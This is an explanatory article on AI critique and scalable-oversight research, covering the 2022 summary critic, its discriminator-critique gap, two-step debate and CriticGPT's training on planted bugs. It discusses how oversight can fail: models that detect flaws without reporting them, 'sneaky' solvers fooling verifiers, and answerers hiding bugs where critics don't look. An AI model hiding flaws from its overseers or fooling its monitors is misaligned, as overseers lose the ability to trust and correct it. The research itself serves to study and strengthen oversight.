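The researchers compared five models. Because the models had been trained on different collections of text, the number of parameters was not a fair measure of ability, so the researchers ranked them by how well they predicted the labelers' writing after fine-tuning. Labelers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and in more than 30% of the strongest model's. The stronger models' summaries were also harder to criticise when a labeler had already found a flaw in them. Even so, labelers more often judged the stronger models' critiques of their own summaries to be helpful.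 This was true whether or not the researchers excluded summaries that seemed flawless, for which a model required to write a critique is likely to write an unhelpful one.

Labelers found critiques written by people helpful substantially more often than those from the best critic model. But that model did better than InstructGPT, OpenAI's general instruction-following model, which received only instructions or a few examples. Saunders and colleagues were surprised by how helpful InstructGPT's critiques were, since nobody had trained it for this task.

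Human verdicts are an uncertain way to measure this trend, because labelers may fail to notice the flaws in a strong model's work. The team therefore added four tasks in which a program could check both the answer and the critique:

- Adding two six-digit numbers, where a critique names a wrong digit and corrects it.
- Finding true or false values that satisfy a logical formula, where a critique names a clause that the values leave unsatisfied.
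- Putting words in alphabetical order, where a critique names two neighbours in the wrong order, or a missing or extra word.
- Answering several multiple-choice questions about a passage, where a critique picks out a wrong answer and gives the right one.

The logical formula task is closest to the theory behind debate, since a judge can quickly check one clause. On these tasks, larger models generally wrote better critiques of their flawed answers, but the pattern was less clear than for summaries.

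Saunders and colleagues wrote that they had "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend." They did not know whether the trend would hold if both the answers and the critiques were trained with reinforcement learning. The training data also contained more critiques of capable models' answers, which could have favoured the larger models, though the team thought this effect was small. Their caution seems justified, because five models trained to imitate people cannot show what would happen once a model is rewarded for writing answers that evaluators fail to fault. The study also found that models could detect some flaws without explaining them, and that this gap was not shrinking as models improved.

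### An easy task and a failed comparison

People do not find these summaries especially hard to evaluate. It takes them up to about ten minutes, so a critic can save them little time and find little that they could not find themselves. A member of the team argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that the 50% gain was "a surprisingly strong result" because the model was not superhuman and the task was not difficult. The paper is more cautious and warns that a good result on an easy task may not carry over to a harder one.

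The critiques more likely helped labelers by pointing out flaws they had overlooked than by supplying knowledge they lacked. Lapses of attention are probably a common reason for missing flaws in short summaries, and a critic that has learned from the same group of labelers is well placed to help with these. Saunders and colleagues similarly describe the model as a way to "bootstrap our labelers to be more careful". A second human reader might have caught many of the same flaws, but the experiment did not include one. A critic trained to imitate the labelers would have helped much less with a problem that none of them understood.

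The study also had no independent way to settle what counted as a flaw. Two labelers could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether a summary of a story is wrong to leave out a minor character. Labelers agreed about 75% of the time when they compared two answers, and no more often when they compared two critiques. This is some evidence against the assumption that help is easier to evaluate than the original answer, but it does not refute it, because deciding which of two true complaints is more useful can be harder than checking whether one of them is true. Still, the study gives little direct evidence that critiques of summaries were easier to judge than the summaries.

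For some questions, the assumption may be false. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking a model how to solve climate change. Checking its answer could raise difficult economic questions, and answering those might require predicting the effects of climate change. On matters of taste, labelers may want different things, so that no answer could satisfy all of them. The researchers thought critics might still be useful there, because each person could choose which criticisms mattered.

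The most important negative result is in an appendix. The team had first tried to use critiques to help labelers compare two answers, the judgement that RLHF normally uses. They took the combined verdict of five unassisted people as correct and tested whether critiques brought a single labeler closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the model's critiques produced only a small one, within the noise. Labelers did make their comparisons faster, but measuring the effect on accuracy clearly would have needed far more labelling, and the team dropped the experiment.

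Human critiques helped, so the format could work, and the weak point was probably the quality of the model's critiques. The published gains were in finding flaws, and the study did not show that the critic improved the choices used to train a reward model. It also did not train a summariser on the assisted judgements, which would have been the next step in recursive reward modeling.

In the commentary, the former colleague called the work "probably the best published example" of AI helping people evaluate AI outputs in a realistic setting, but "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach would work for alignment in practice. Saunders and colleagues wanted to move to harder tasks with more objective answers, and coding was their first suggestion.

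## Flaws a model detects but does not explain, and a first test of two-step debate, 2022

A critic can alert a judge only to the flaws it describes. The 2022 summary model also gave each answer a critiqueability score, the probability it assigned to the answer containing a flaw. If a summary gets a high score but the model's critiques mention only its spelling, the score may reflect an error that the critiques leave out. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this gap by comparing how well a model generates answers, discriminates between good and bad ones, and criticises them.

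### Three abilities on one scale

These abilities are hard to compare because one produces a summary, another a probability, and the third a sentence of criticism. The researchers used each to pick one of N answers (N was 2 in the main results), then measured the quality of the picks.

- **Generating (G):** take an answer at random. Its expected quality is the model's average quality.
- **Discriminating (D):** take the answer with the lowest critiqueability score.
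- **Criticising (C):** have the model write one critique of each answer, and have a person judge whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. Take the answer that comes off best.

On the four tasks with checkable answers, a program replaced the person and judged only whether a critique was valid. The discriminator-critique gap is D minus C.

Suppose the model writes two functions for the "/safedir" task, one with the startswith check and one that compares whole folders. It gives them critiqueability scores of 0.7 and 0.3, so D picks the second, which is safe. But its critique of each function is that FileAccessError is undefined. Both critiques are true and equally trivial, so C has to choose at random. Over many such pairs, D always picks the safe function and C picks it half the time, which is a large positive gap.

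One of the paper's measures of quality is a win rate. To see its upper limit, compare a perfect selector's choice with an answer drawn at random from the same N. The random draw is the very same answer with probability 1/N, which counts as half a win. Otherwise the perfect selector wins. Its win rate is therefore

(1 − 1/N) + ½ × 1/N = 1 − 1/(2N)

With two answers, a perfect selector has a win rate of 75%, and one that chooses at random has a win rate of 50%. Because these are only 25 points apart, a modest difference in win rate can reflect a large difference in how well selectors choose.

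Ties narrow the range further. When an answer can only be right or wrong, the win rate is (1 + a − g)/2, where g is the accuracy of the average answer and a is the accuracy of the chosen answers. If 40% of a model's functions are safe, both functions are flawed in 36% of pairs. A perfect selector fails only on those pairs, so a is 64% and the highest possible win rate is 62%.

Plain accuracy at spotting flawed answers would have been a poor measure for Saunders and colleagues to report. A discriminator can raise it by recognising which questions are hard, even if it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question. The five models also produced flawed answers at very different rates, which would have distorted a comparison between them.

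### Where criticism fell short

Picking answers by either score or critique beat picking at random, except where a model could not do the task at all. In his commentary on the study, Paul Christiano highlighted one such result, in which the model wrote eight summaries and kept the one it predicted would be hardest to criticise. He called this a large win and guessed that RLHF would have produced a similar gain.

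The discriminator-critique gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, the logical-formula task. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers, for multiple-choice reading questions from the RACE dataset, and, according to an appendix, for alphabetical ordering. On summaries the gap stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. On most of the checkable tasks it may have fallen with model size, but on RACE the trend was the opposite. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task and that nobody could yet say whether it can be closed in general.

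A single critique is a small sample of what a model can write, so part of the gap on summaries might have been due to chance. To check this, the team had the model write eight critiques of each answer, then showed a person either the one with the highest helpfulness score or all eight. Both methods picked better summaries than one ordinary critique did. Showing all eight worked best, but still seemed to fall short of the discriminator.

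Using critiques to choose among four summaries gave better results than using them to choose between two. Choosing among eight may have given worse results than choosing among four, though the data were noisy. If the drop was real, choosing among eight sometimes picked summaries whose flaws the critic tended to miss. Training a model against such a critic would apply far more selection pressure than choosing among eight.

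### How a critic can beat a discriminator

The gap can be negative, even though explaining a flaw would seem to require detecting it, because of how the researchers measured C. Whoever checks the critique supplies information that the discriminator never gets.

Suppose a model is given two answers to an addition problem, one right and one wrong, and has no idea which is which. As a discriminator, it picks the right answer half the time. As a critic, it has to name a wrong digit and its correct value for each answer, so it guesses. The program rejects every critique of the right answer, because that answer has no wrong digit. If the guess about the wrong answer is correct 40% of the time, the program exposes the error in those cases. In the other 60%, neither critique is valid and a coin toss decides. C then picks the right answer in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, of cases, even though the model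 cannot tell which answer is right.

Saunders and colleagues called this a search effect and expected it to become small for very capable models. They also considered it a real advantage of having a person check the critiques, which seems fair, because a critic that raises doubtful points is useful to a judge who can easily dismiss the bad ones. They suspected that the negative gaps would disappear if the model's own helpfulness score replaced the program's check, but did not test this. C could also score higher because writing out a critique might help a model reason about an answer, and because sampling many critiques uses more computation than producing one score.

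### What a positive gap says about oversight

When OpenAI announced the study, it interpreted the positive gap as a sign that models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate", and called reducing the gap an important priority. It was concerned about models that might try to mislead their supervisors or hide information, and wanted equally capable assistants to point out what people overlook.

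The experiment does not establish that the model knows what is wrong with an answer it marks as flawed. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator may recognise a particular labeler's writing style and guess that this labeler's answers often have flaws. It would then be right more often than chance without identifying any flaw. Similarly, almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, but few people could say why a particular cat is not a dog. A positive gap shows that the score carries information missing from the critiques. Some of that information may be an explanation the model left out, and some may be a statistical guess that nobody could explain.

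Training suffers in either case. Suppose a model can write a sound function but cannot explain what is wrong with the startswith version. Human judges who depend on its critiques will approve both, so training never discourages the flawed one. In a discussion they label highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues argue that developers should at least make a model as good at criticising answers as at writing them. Closing the discriminator-critique gap is a more ambitious goal. If a model could explain to people why every poor answer is poor, they would easily notice misleading answers.

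Even if the discriminator is better at detecting flaws, developers who train directly on its score are limited by the human labels it learned from. If no labeler has ever thought of the folder "/safedir_old", the labels will mark startswith as secure and the discriminator will learn to agree. A model that predicts which critiques people will accept is less limited by what labelers already know, because people can confirm the sibling-folder problem once somebody mentions it. A critic could therefore expose a vulnerability that no labeler knew about. The 2022 critic was unlikely to do so because it was trained only to imitate labelers.

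A model still cannot put some problems into words at all. Saunders and colleagues list this as one limit of their whole approach and say it may be a core difficulty of alignment.

### Later attempts to measure the gap

A year later, in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Jan Leike described to Daniel Filan a version of the measurement that uses planted flaws. Somebody adds a subtle flaw to a good answer. Developers fine-tune a model to tell the two versions apart and measure its accuracy as a discriminator, then count how often it mentions the flaw when asked for a critique. Leike said that a large difference between the two numbers would be "very worrying". A small one would be somewhat reassuring, because if a copy of the model had hidden malicious code in a program, the critic would presumably recognise and report it.

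This assumes that fine-tuning can extract whatever the model has represented about the flaw. Leike argued that it can, because fine-tuning can adjust every weight and so has access to every internal activation. To illustrate, he used a deliberately unrealistic example in which one neuron indicates whether code is bad. The number of labelled examples needed to find that neuron grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so about 30 would be enough to find one in a billion.

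Filan objected that the discriminator might learn to detect what seems wrong to people, and that a critic trained on people's approval could miss the same flaws. Leike replied that when a model plants the flaw, people can read the reason the altered version is worse and check it. He conceded that this would not strictly be ground truth, but he preferred it to relying on experts, who disagree about hard questions, or on judges who know too little. In a preliminary experiment, people who could not program had tried to find problems in code with a model's help but had not known what to ask.

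McAleese and colleagues tested the assumption in 2024. They paid people to insert subtle bugs into model-written code, which they called tampering, and trained discriminators to recognise the altered programs. In the 10% of cases where their largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The team tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract a model's knowledge, and left the gap to future work.

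That result cannot show whether critics or discriminators were better overall, because the researchers selected the cases in which the discriminator did worst and reported no matching figure for cases in which the critic failed and the discriminator succeeded. A critic can also list several problems and get credit if one of them is the known bug, while a discriminator must give a single verdict. The finding still weakens the reassurance Leike hoped for, since a small gap could simply mean that the discriminator was poor.

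Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, studied the related question of whether correct verdicts come with correct explanations. They gave 64 pairs of functions to four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. One function in each pair had a use-after-free bug, meaning that the program keeps using memory it has already released, and the other was the patched version. Two security experts checked the explanations. The paper reports that about 60% of correct "vulnerable or safe" verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. In its opening example, a model correctly reports a use-after-free bug but attributes it to a function that releases no memory, because an outdated comment suggests that it releases some.

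The models differed widely, which the headline figure doesn't show. Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as known vulnerabilities, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol cited none, but 28% of its responses contained unverifiable claims. More importantly for the discriminator-critique gap, the verdicts were right only 46–60% of the time, when guessing would have achieved 50%. Many of the correct verdicts were probably luck, and a bad explanation for a lucky guess isn't evidence that the model knew something it failed to explain. The study is a good reason not to trust an explanation merely because the verdict is right, but it provides little evidence about whether the gap has narrowed since 2022.

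### Two verdicts from the same critique

When a critic does not point out a flaw, the harm depends on how the judge is allowed to use its critiques. In two-step debate, the judge evaluates only the critique, and the answer counts as good if the judge rejects that critique. In recursive reward modeling, the judge reads the critiques but still evaluates the answer itself.

| | Two-step debate | Two-step recursive reward modeling |
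|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Critiques | Critiques, and also answers with a critic's help |
| What the answering model learns to produce | Answers with no critique that people judge valid | Answers in which people find no flaw, even with help |
| Level in the complexity hierarchy | 2 | 2 |

In two-step debate, a judge who rejects the critic's only complaint about the startswith function as false thereby accepts the function. In recursive reward modeling, the same judge could reject the complaint, then read the code and notice the sibling folder problem unaided. Two-step debate also fails a safe function when the critic correctly points out a misspelt comment, unless the judge's instructions say to ignore trivial flaws. A judge who rates the answer itself can take off half a point instead.

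In theory, two-step debate and recursive reward modeling are equally powerful. Two-step debate corresponds to the level-two formula, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), with x as the answer and y as the critique. Recursive reward modeling can be modelled as a judge who consults an assistant able to solve any problem in NP. "Is there a flaw in x that I would recognise if you showed it to me?" is such a problem, because a recognisable flaw is easy to check once found. The judge asks this question and accepts x if the assistant says no, so the accepted answers are exactly those for which H(q, x, y) holds for every y.

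The equivalence assumes a perfect critic. With real critics, the methods are not equivalent, because only recursive reward modeling gives the person a chance to make up for what the critic missed.

### Choosing between honest and misleading summaries

The experiment with assisted labelers had already tested one part of recursive reward modeling, whether people find more flaws with a critic's help. An appendix to the 2022 paper examines the corresponding question for two-step debate, whether verdicts on critiques separate good answers from bad ones as well as direct verdicts on the answers do.

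The researchers tested two ways for their largest model to pick the honest summary from each of their pairs of honest and misleading summaries. The direct method chose the summary with the lower critiqueability score. The debate-like method sampled N critiques of each summary, kept the one with the highest helpfulness score for each summary, and chose the summary whose best critique scored lower. The helpfulness score replaced the human judge during the test, and no model was trained on the verdicts.

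Picking by critiques became more accurate as N grew, but it never matched the critiqueability score and appeared to level off below it. Saunders and colleagues inferred that a naive two-step debate would work worse than ordinary RLHF on this task.

They suspected that the helpfulness score favoured nitpicks. The model had given 0.73 to a critique correcting "principals" to "principles". If an honest summary contained that slip, and the best critique of the planted flaw in the misleading summary scored 0.6, the method would choose the misleading summary. Sampling more critiques makes it more likely that one exposes the planted flaw, but also that one finds a real but trivial fault in the honest summary, which could explain why accuracy levelled off. The team had no model that estimated how severe a flaw was, and expected that training one would help.

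The helpfulness score did carry some information, since the model revised its summaries better with high-scoring critiques than with ordinary ones. Christiano found this somewhat persuasive but not decisive evidence of critique quality, because the revised summaries won only about 60% of comparisons with the originals.

The choice of task also favoured the direct method, because labelers' mistakes on these easy summaries may be mostly lapses of attention. If each labeler misses a given flaw half the time, at random, and never objects to a sound summary, about half the labels on flawed summaries will report a flaw, and none on sound summaries will. With enough of these labels, a discriminator will still learn to rank the summaries correctly. But more labels won't help if every labeler misses the same flaw every time. Debate was meant to correct such systematic errors, and the test offered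 few opportunities to do so.

Saunders and colleagues proposed a fairer test using logical formulas of the form "there is an x such that for every y, this statement is true". A model proposes x, and a critic looks for a y that makes the statement false. Anyone can check a particular y by substituting it into the statement, but judging x directly means considering every possible y. Judging critiques should therefore be much easier to learn than judging answers.

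Later systems again accept an answer if no critique of it holds up, but they check the critiques more strictly. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires a critic to supply a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test, and accepts the critique only if a verifier upholds the witness within a fixed budget. A spelling correction would not normally qualify as an error in a mathematical answer. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for olympiad proofs in which a model reports errors and another step reviews the reports. The system accepts a proof only after it passes five checks in a row, because a verifier that misses an error once may catch it the next time, though repetition helps much less with an error that the verifier misses every time.

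In 2022, OpenAI concluded that debate might be harder to get started than recursive reward modeling. Two-step debate needs a helpfulness model reliable enough to decide the verdict, whereas a person who sees several critiques can ignore the bad ones and still benefit from the rest.

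## How CriticGPT was trained to find bugs in code, 2024

OpenAI kept using recursive reward modeling when it moved from summaries to code. McAleese and colleagues call the 2022 summary critic the closest predecessor of CriticGPT. Saunders and colleagues had trained that critic only to imitate labelers, whereas the CriticGPT team used RLHF and larger models on harder, real-world tasks. McAleese and colleagues give less attention to debate, which they cite among several oversight methods that researchers proposed before anyone could build them. They note that debate experiments had mostly used a "toy setting" of multiple-choice questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read.

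The CriticGPT researchers belonged to OpenAI's superalignment team, which Jan Leike managed. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) describes the project as seeing how far the team could push one of the simplest oversight techniques, training a model to point out flaws.

McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modeling. They did not know when a second step would become worthwhile, or whether critiques would work for it. Leike had sketched what that step might look like in the 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If the only way to prove that a program has a bug is to write a complicated test, a person may need another assistant, which CriticGPT does not have, to find mistakes in the test.

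The team chose code partly because OpenAI planned to build an AI assistant for alignment research, which involves a lot of programming, and partly because less buggy code would be useful immediately. Identifying bugs also depends less on taste than identifying omissions from a summary, so people can check critiques of code more easily. But as Leike had told Filan in 2023, people usually describe the program they want vaguely, and it can be unclear whether something is a bug.

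Almost all the questions and answers came from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The team selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. The critic receives a question and this code, then writes a critique that quotes passages from the code and comments on what is wrong with each.

### Hiding bugs from an earlier critic

The team paid contractors to insert bugs into ChatGPT's code, partly because many of its answers contain no serious bug and so give a critic little to learn from. The contractors came from the pool that helped to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

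Suppose ChatGPT has written a safe function for the "/safedir" task, one that compares paths folder by folder. A contractor replaces the comparison with `startswith`, then describes the bug as if in a code review, perhaps writing that the function would now open files in "/safedir_old". Finally, the contractor asks an existing critic for three critiques of the altered function and checks that at least one misses the bug.

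This last rule is fairly lenient. If the critic catches a particular bug with probability p each time, it misses the bug at least once in three attempts with probability

1 − p³

A bug that the critic catches half the time passes the test about 88% of the time, and one it catches nine times out of ten passes about 27% of the time. The rule mainly excludes bugs that the critic almost always finds. The team did not enforce it strictly, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the researchers to find. They replaced the contractors' critic twice during the project. As a result, much of the data contains bugs that ChatGPT sometimes missed, and much contains bugs that an early CriticGPT sometimes missed.

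The 2022 study had already used planted flaws, testing its critic on misleading summaries. In his 2023 talk, Leike recommended the method for measuring progress in oversight generally, and credited it to a colleague, apparently William Saunders. Its advantage is that nobody needs to know how good the original answer was, only that the altered version is worse. CriticGPT's developers used planted flaws for training as well as testing.

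An audience member at that talk pointed out that a model might learn to recognise that somebody had edited an answer, without understanding what was wrong with it. A contractor might name variables differently from ChatGPT, for example. McAleese and colleagues checked for obvious giveaways by training discriminators to tell tampered code from untouched code. Small models had difficulty with this, which suggests there were no crude clues. Larger models did better, but it is unclear from their scores whether they were recognising bugs or traces of editing. A critic is less likely to benefit from such traces because it has to describe the bug to get credit for finding it, although they could still help it work out where to look.

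### Why a known bug makes ratings more reliable

A contractor who doesn't know of a bug in the code has to work out what is wrong with it before deciding which of two critiques is better. Critics are supposed to help with this task. The contractor may be unable to check an obscure claim, overlook a serious bug that both critiques missed, or prefer the critique that reads better.

CriticGPT's full review of the "/safedir" function shows how this could happen. Besides the warning about `startswith`, it included a complaint that the function opened files only for reading, which could be a problem for a user who wanted to write to them. The task does not mention writing to files, and McAleese and colleagues say that CriticGPT overstated the severity of some of its complaints about this function. If one critique contained only that complaint and another only the warning, a contractor who hadn't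 thought of "/safedir_old" might well choose the wrong one, whereas a contractor who had just inserted the bug would know what to look for.

The agreement figures fit this explanation. Contractors often disagreed about which critique of an ordinary, low-rated ChatGPT answer was better. They agreed significantly more often when the code contained an inserted bug and they could read its description. They also agreed more about whether a critique mentioned that bug than about whether it contained nitpicks or left out serious problems.

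Two people who have read the same description of a bug can agree on a rating and still be wrong. They may both overrate a critique that mentions the bug but is otherwise poor, or undervalue one that finds a different, equally serious problem. CriticGPT seems to have specialised during training, as McAleese and colleagues found that it learned to leave out many types of error that were less common among the inserted bugs.

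McAleese and colleagues also trained critics using only comparisons made on unmodified code. These critics did much worse at finding both inserted bugs and bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code. The team suspects that contractors' disagreements about unmodified code led to a worse reward model and therefore a worse critic.

That is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. GPT-4 did the rating in place of people, and the team published no scores. The amount of data may also have mattered. The token counts that McAleese and colleagues give imply about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones, although they write that tampering supplied the "large majority" of the training data. Leaving out the tampered answers would have removed more than half of the examples unless the team replaced them, which they do not mention doing. The experiment is good evidence that the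 tampered data was valuable, but weaker evidence that it was valuable because the bugs were known.

### From a rating form to a trained critic

After inserting a bug, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. Contractors rated every critique from 1 to 7 on each of these questions, with 4 meaning "I'm unsure" on all but the last:

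| Question | A rating of 1 means | A rating of 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Does the critique point out the known bug? | It definitely misses it | It definitely includes it |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problem? | It misses problems | It mentions them all |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain a hallucinated bug? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
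| How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best |

The form recorded each critique's strengths and weaknesses separately, which helped when no critique was best in every respect. For example, one critique might describe a serious bug correctly but also make a false claim, while another makes two trivial but true complaints. The contractor still had to decide which critique was better overall. Contractors were instructed to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

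Contractors also had to explain their ratings, and a more experienced colleague reviewed a sample of each contractor's tasks (a median of 14%). Contractors showed a clear bias toward their own descriptions, usually rating them more highly than an independent rater did, although they occasionally admitted that a model had written a better one.

Contractors saw four critiques of each answer. A model wrote all four for unmodified answers and three of the four for tampered ones. Four critiques form six pairs, which gives roughly 78,000 pairs across the dataset. The reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings. Their answers about known bugs, nitpicks and hallucinated bugs did not become separate rewards, so they affected training only as far as they influenced those rankings.

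The critic then wrote critiques of code from the same dataset, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a training algorithm, adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model. The 2022 critic imitated labelers, but CriticGPT could earn a high score for a comment that no contractor would have thought of, as long as the reward model detected that it was useful.

McAleese and colleagues kept the process close to ChatGPT's training to see what the critique data added. Both models started from the same saved state of a GPT-4 model, and CriticGPT received less additional training than ChatGPT. CriticGPT's reward model was trained on all the comparisons of critiques, plus as many of ChatGPT's ordinary comparisons as the computing budget allowed.

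The contractor knew which bug the code contained, but the reward model must also score critiques of new code, which comes with no description of its bugs. It has to estimate whether a complaint is right from the code and the critique alone. If it fails to detect that a `startswith` check lets in a sibling folder, it may give the same score to a true warning and an equally confident false one. Tampering makes the human ratings more reliable, but the critic learns only what the reward model has learned from them.

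### Searching for a more complete critique

PPO alone produced a critic that made fewer claims but got more of them right. To get longer critiques without training another model, the team used Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS). Beam search is a standard technique that extends several versions of a text in parallel and keeps only the most promising. Forcing makes the critic keep quoting code when it would otherwise have stopped.

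The procedure works as follows:

1. Start the critique with the mark that opens a quotation, so that the critic has to begin by quoting a passage of the code. Sample four complete critiques from this start.
2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end marker from each of the two, along with the last paragraph if it quotes no code. Add the opening mark again and sample four continuations of each.
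4. Keep the best two and repeat, for four rounds in total.
5. Rank all the critiques from all four rounds and return the one with the highest final score.

CriticGPT tends to end a critique with a general remark, such as a sentence saying that the programmer must fix these issues. Step 3 deletes that remark so that the model can add another specific complaint.

The first round produces four critiques. Each of the other three rounds starts from two critiques and produces four continuations of each, so it adds eight. With n for the number of samples, k for the number of critiques kept and d for the number of rounds, the total is

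n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × (4 − 1) + 1] = 28

The final score of each critique is

reward model score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

A highlighted passage is a quotation from the code with a comment attached. The length modifier says how much reward the developers will give up for one more of them. The following invented scores show its effect:

| Critique | Reward model score | Highlighted passages | Final score, modifier 0 | Final score, modifier 0.2 | Final score, modifier 0.6 |
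|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 2 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 4 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 3.1 |
| Long | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | **3.2** |

The medium critique ranks above the short one when the modifier exceeds 0.15, and the long one ranks first when the modifier exceeds 0.5. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlighted passages. The standard version of CriticGPT uses the setting that averages four.

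A higher modifier generally raises recall and lowers precision. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings and train a separate model for each setting, which was too expensive. FSBS at least lets developers change the balance without retraining the critic.

The search depends heavily on the reward model, which determines what survives each round and supplies one of the two parts of the final score. If the reward model gives high scores to a certain kind of false complaint, generating 28 critiques gives the critic more chances to produce one. The search also requires at least one quotation in every critique, even when the code is perfect. The 2022 critic had a similar limitation, since its input always included a statement that there was something to criticise.

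FSBS could not replace training. When the team applied it to ordinary ChatGPT with the same reward model, the critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision.

### High ratings without an opponent

CriticGPT is rewarded for writing critiques that the reward model predicts people will rate highly, whether or not they change anyone's opinion of the code, while a debater is rewarded for beating an opponent. Leike acknowledged in 2024 that helpfulness was not the team's ultimate goal. The question was whether training a critic to be helpful would also make people better at judging answers.

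CriticGPT's training differs most clearly from debate in its handling of false complaints, because no opponent is rewarded for rebutting them. The rating form partly makes up for this by asking contractors about hallucinated bugs, but they have to spot these without help, because the description of the inserted bug doesn't cover a critique's other claims. Contractors also agreed with each other less on questions where they had no known bug to refer to. Tampering therefore probably does more to reward finding real bugs than to punish inventing them, although the experiments did not test this directly.

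In the 2023 interview, Filan worried that people might accidentally train a critic to write complaints that merely sounded right, then use it to train another that was even better at this. Leike thought the concern was valid and suggested deliberately training a deceptive model to see whether the oversight method would expose it. Tampering partly protects against this problem, because a persuasive critique that misses the known bug should get a low rating. It protects less well against a critique that mentions the bug but adds several plausible, false complaints.

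CriticGPT's training also did not change ChatGPT, which supplied the answers, because PPO updated only the critic. In two-step debate, the model that writes the function would learn to write functions that survive criticism, ideally by making them safe, but possibly by hiding bugs where the critic does not look. CriticGPT's training creates neither incentive. McAleese and colleagues assumed that helping people catch more bugs would produce better ratings and eventually a better model, but they did not train such a model. They also warned that critics could introduce consistent biases into the ratings.

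In CriticGPT's training, the closest equivalent to a debate opponent was the contractor who hid bugs from the critic. Each time the team gave contractors a newer critic, the contractors had to insert bugs that it sometimes missed, and those bugs became training data. This resembles self-play, except that one side was human and the critic they faced was updated only twice. Unlike a dishonest debater, the contractor then wrote down exactly what the bug was and helped judge who had found it, which made the ratings reliable.

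McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, which would probably make the bugs more like ChatGPT's mistakes. Leike described this as a natural continuation of tampering, with models trying to make flaws as subtle and severe as possible. He also warned in the earlier talk that an assistant might recognise the style of a flaw inserted by a similar model, and so appear better at finding flaws than it was.

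OpenAI did train an adversary in a separate experiment, which Leike described in the same 2024 talk. It trained an honest model to solve school mathematics problems and convince a small verifier that its solutions were right, and it rewarded a "sneaky" model for getting wrong solutions accepted. Leike distinguished this from debate because the two models never answered each other and always kept the same roles. The verifier learned from problems with known answers, but CriticGPT was meant for tasks without an answer key, so its developers had to rely on contractors to plant bugs and record them.

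## What CriticGPT found and where it misled, 2024

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on two sets of faulty code. One contained "inserted bugs", which contractors had hidden in ChatGPT's programs and the team had kept out of the training data. The other contained "detected bugs", which ChatGPT had produced itself, from tasks where an earlier rater had given the code a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

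Both test sets were biased. People had already caught every detected bug, so these bugs tended to be easier for people to find, and they were also less severe. The inserted bugs were harder to find, partly because contractors had tried to choose ones that an existing critic sometimes missed. But CriticGPT had trained on thousands of bugs inserted the same way, so they resembled its training data much more closely than ChatGPT's ordinary mistakes did.

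Contractors again compared four critiques at a time. They had a description of the known bug but did not know whether a person or a model had written each critique. They rated a critique comprehensive if it left out no clear and severe problem.

### What a 63% preference means

On detected bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons. On inserted bugs they preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time. The paper puts such results on the Elo scale, which chess players use for their ratings. If critics A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A's critique is

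P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Solving for the difference in ratings gives

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

A model whose critiques are preferred 63% of the time leads by about 92 Elo points, and one preferred 80% of the time leads by about 241. Elo uses the same curve as the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models but in different units, so a reward gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. Because Elo scores summarise which critiques contractors preferred, they also reflect any mistakes the contractors made about which complaints were true.

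The paper gives three preference rates for detected bugs:

| Comparison | Contractors preferred the former | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval covers about one standard error on each side, so all three results are well clear of 50%. The top and bottom rows are easy to confuse because both round to 63%. The figure in the paper's abstract is for the comparison with people, and the one in OpenAI's announcement is for the comparison with ChatGPT. If the Elo model holds, the two rows also imply that contractors liked ordinary ChatGPT's critiques about as much as human critiques on this set.

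OpenAI also claimed in its announcement that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure, from the middle row, is how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique. It doesn't measure whether assisted reviewers rated the code more accurately.

### The people CriticGPT beat

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The paper shows these catch rates in a bar chart without giving the exact numbers.

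The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%, mostly because a task was broken or not in English. By comparison, the judges in the 2022 debate experiment by Parrish and colleagues had 90 seconds.

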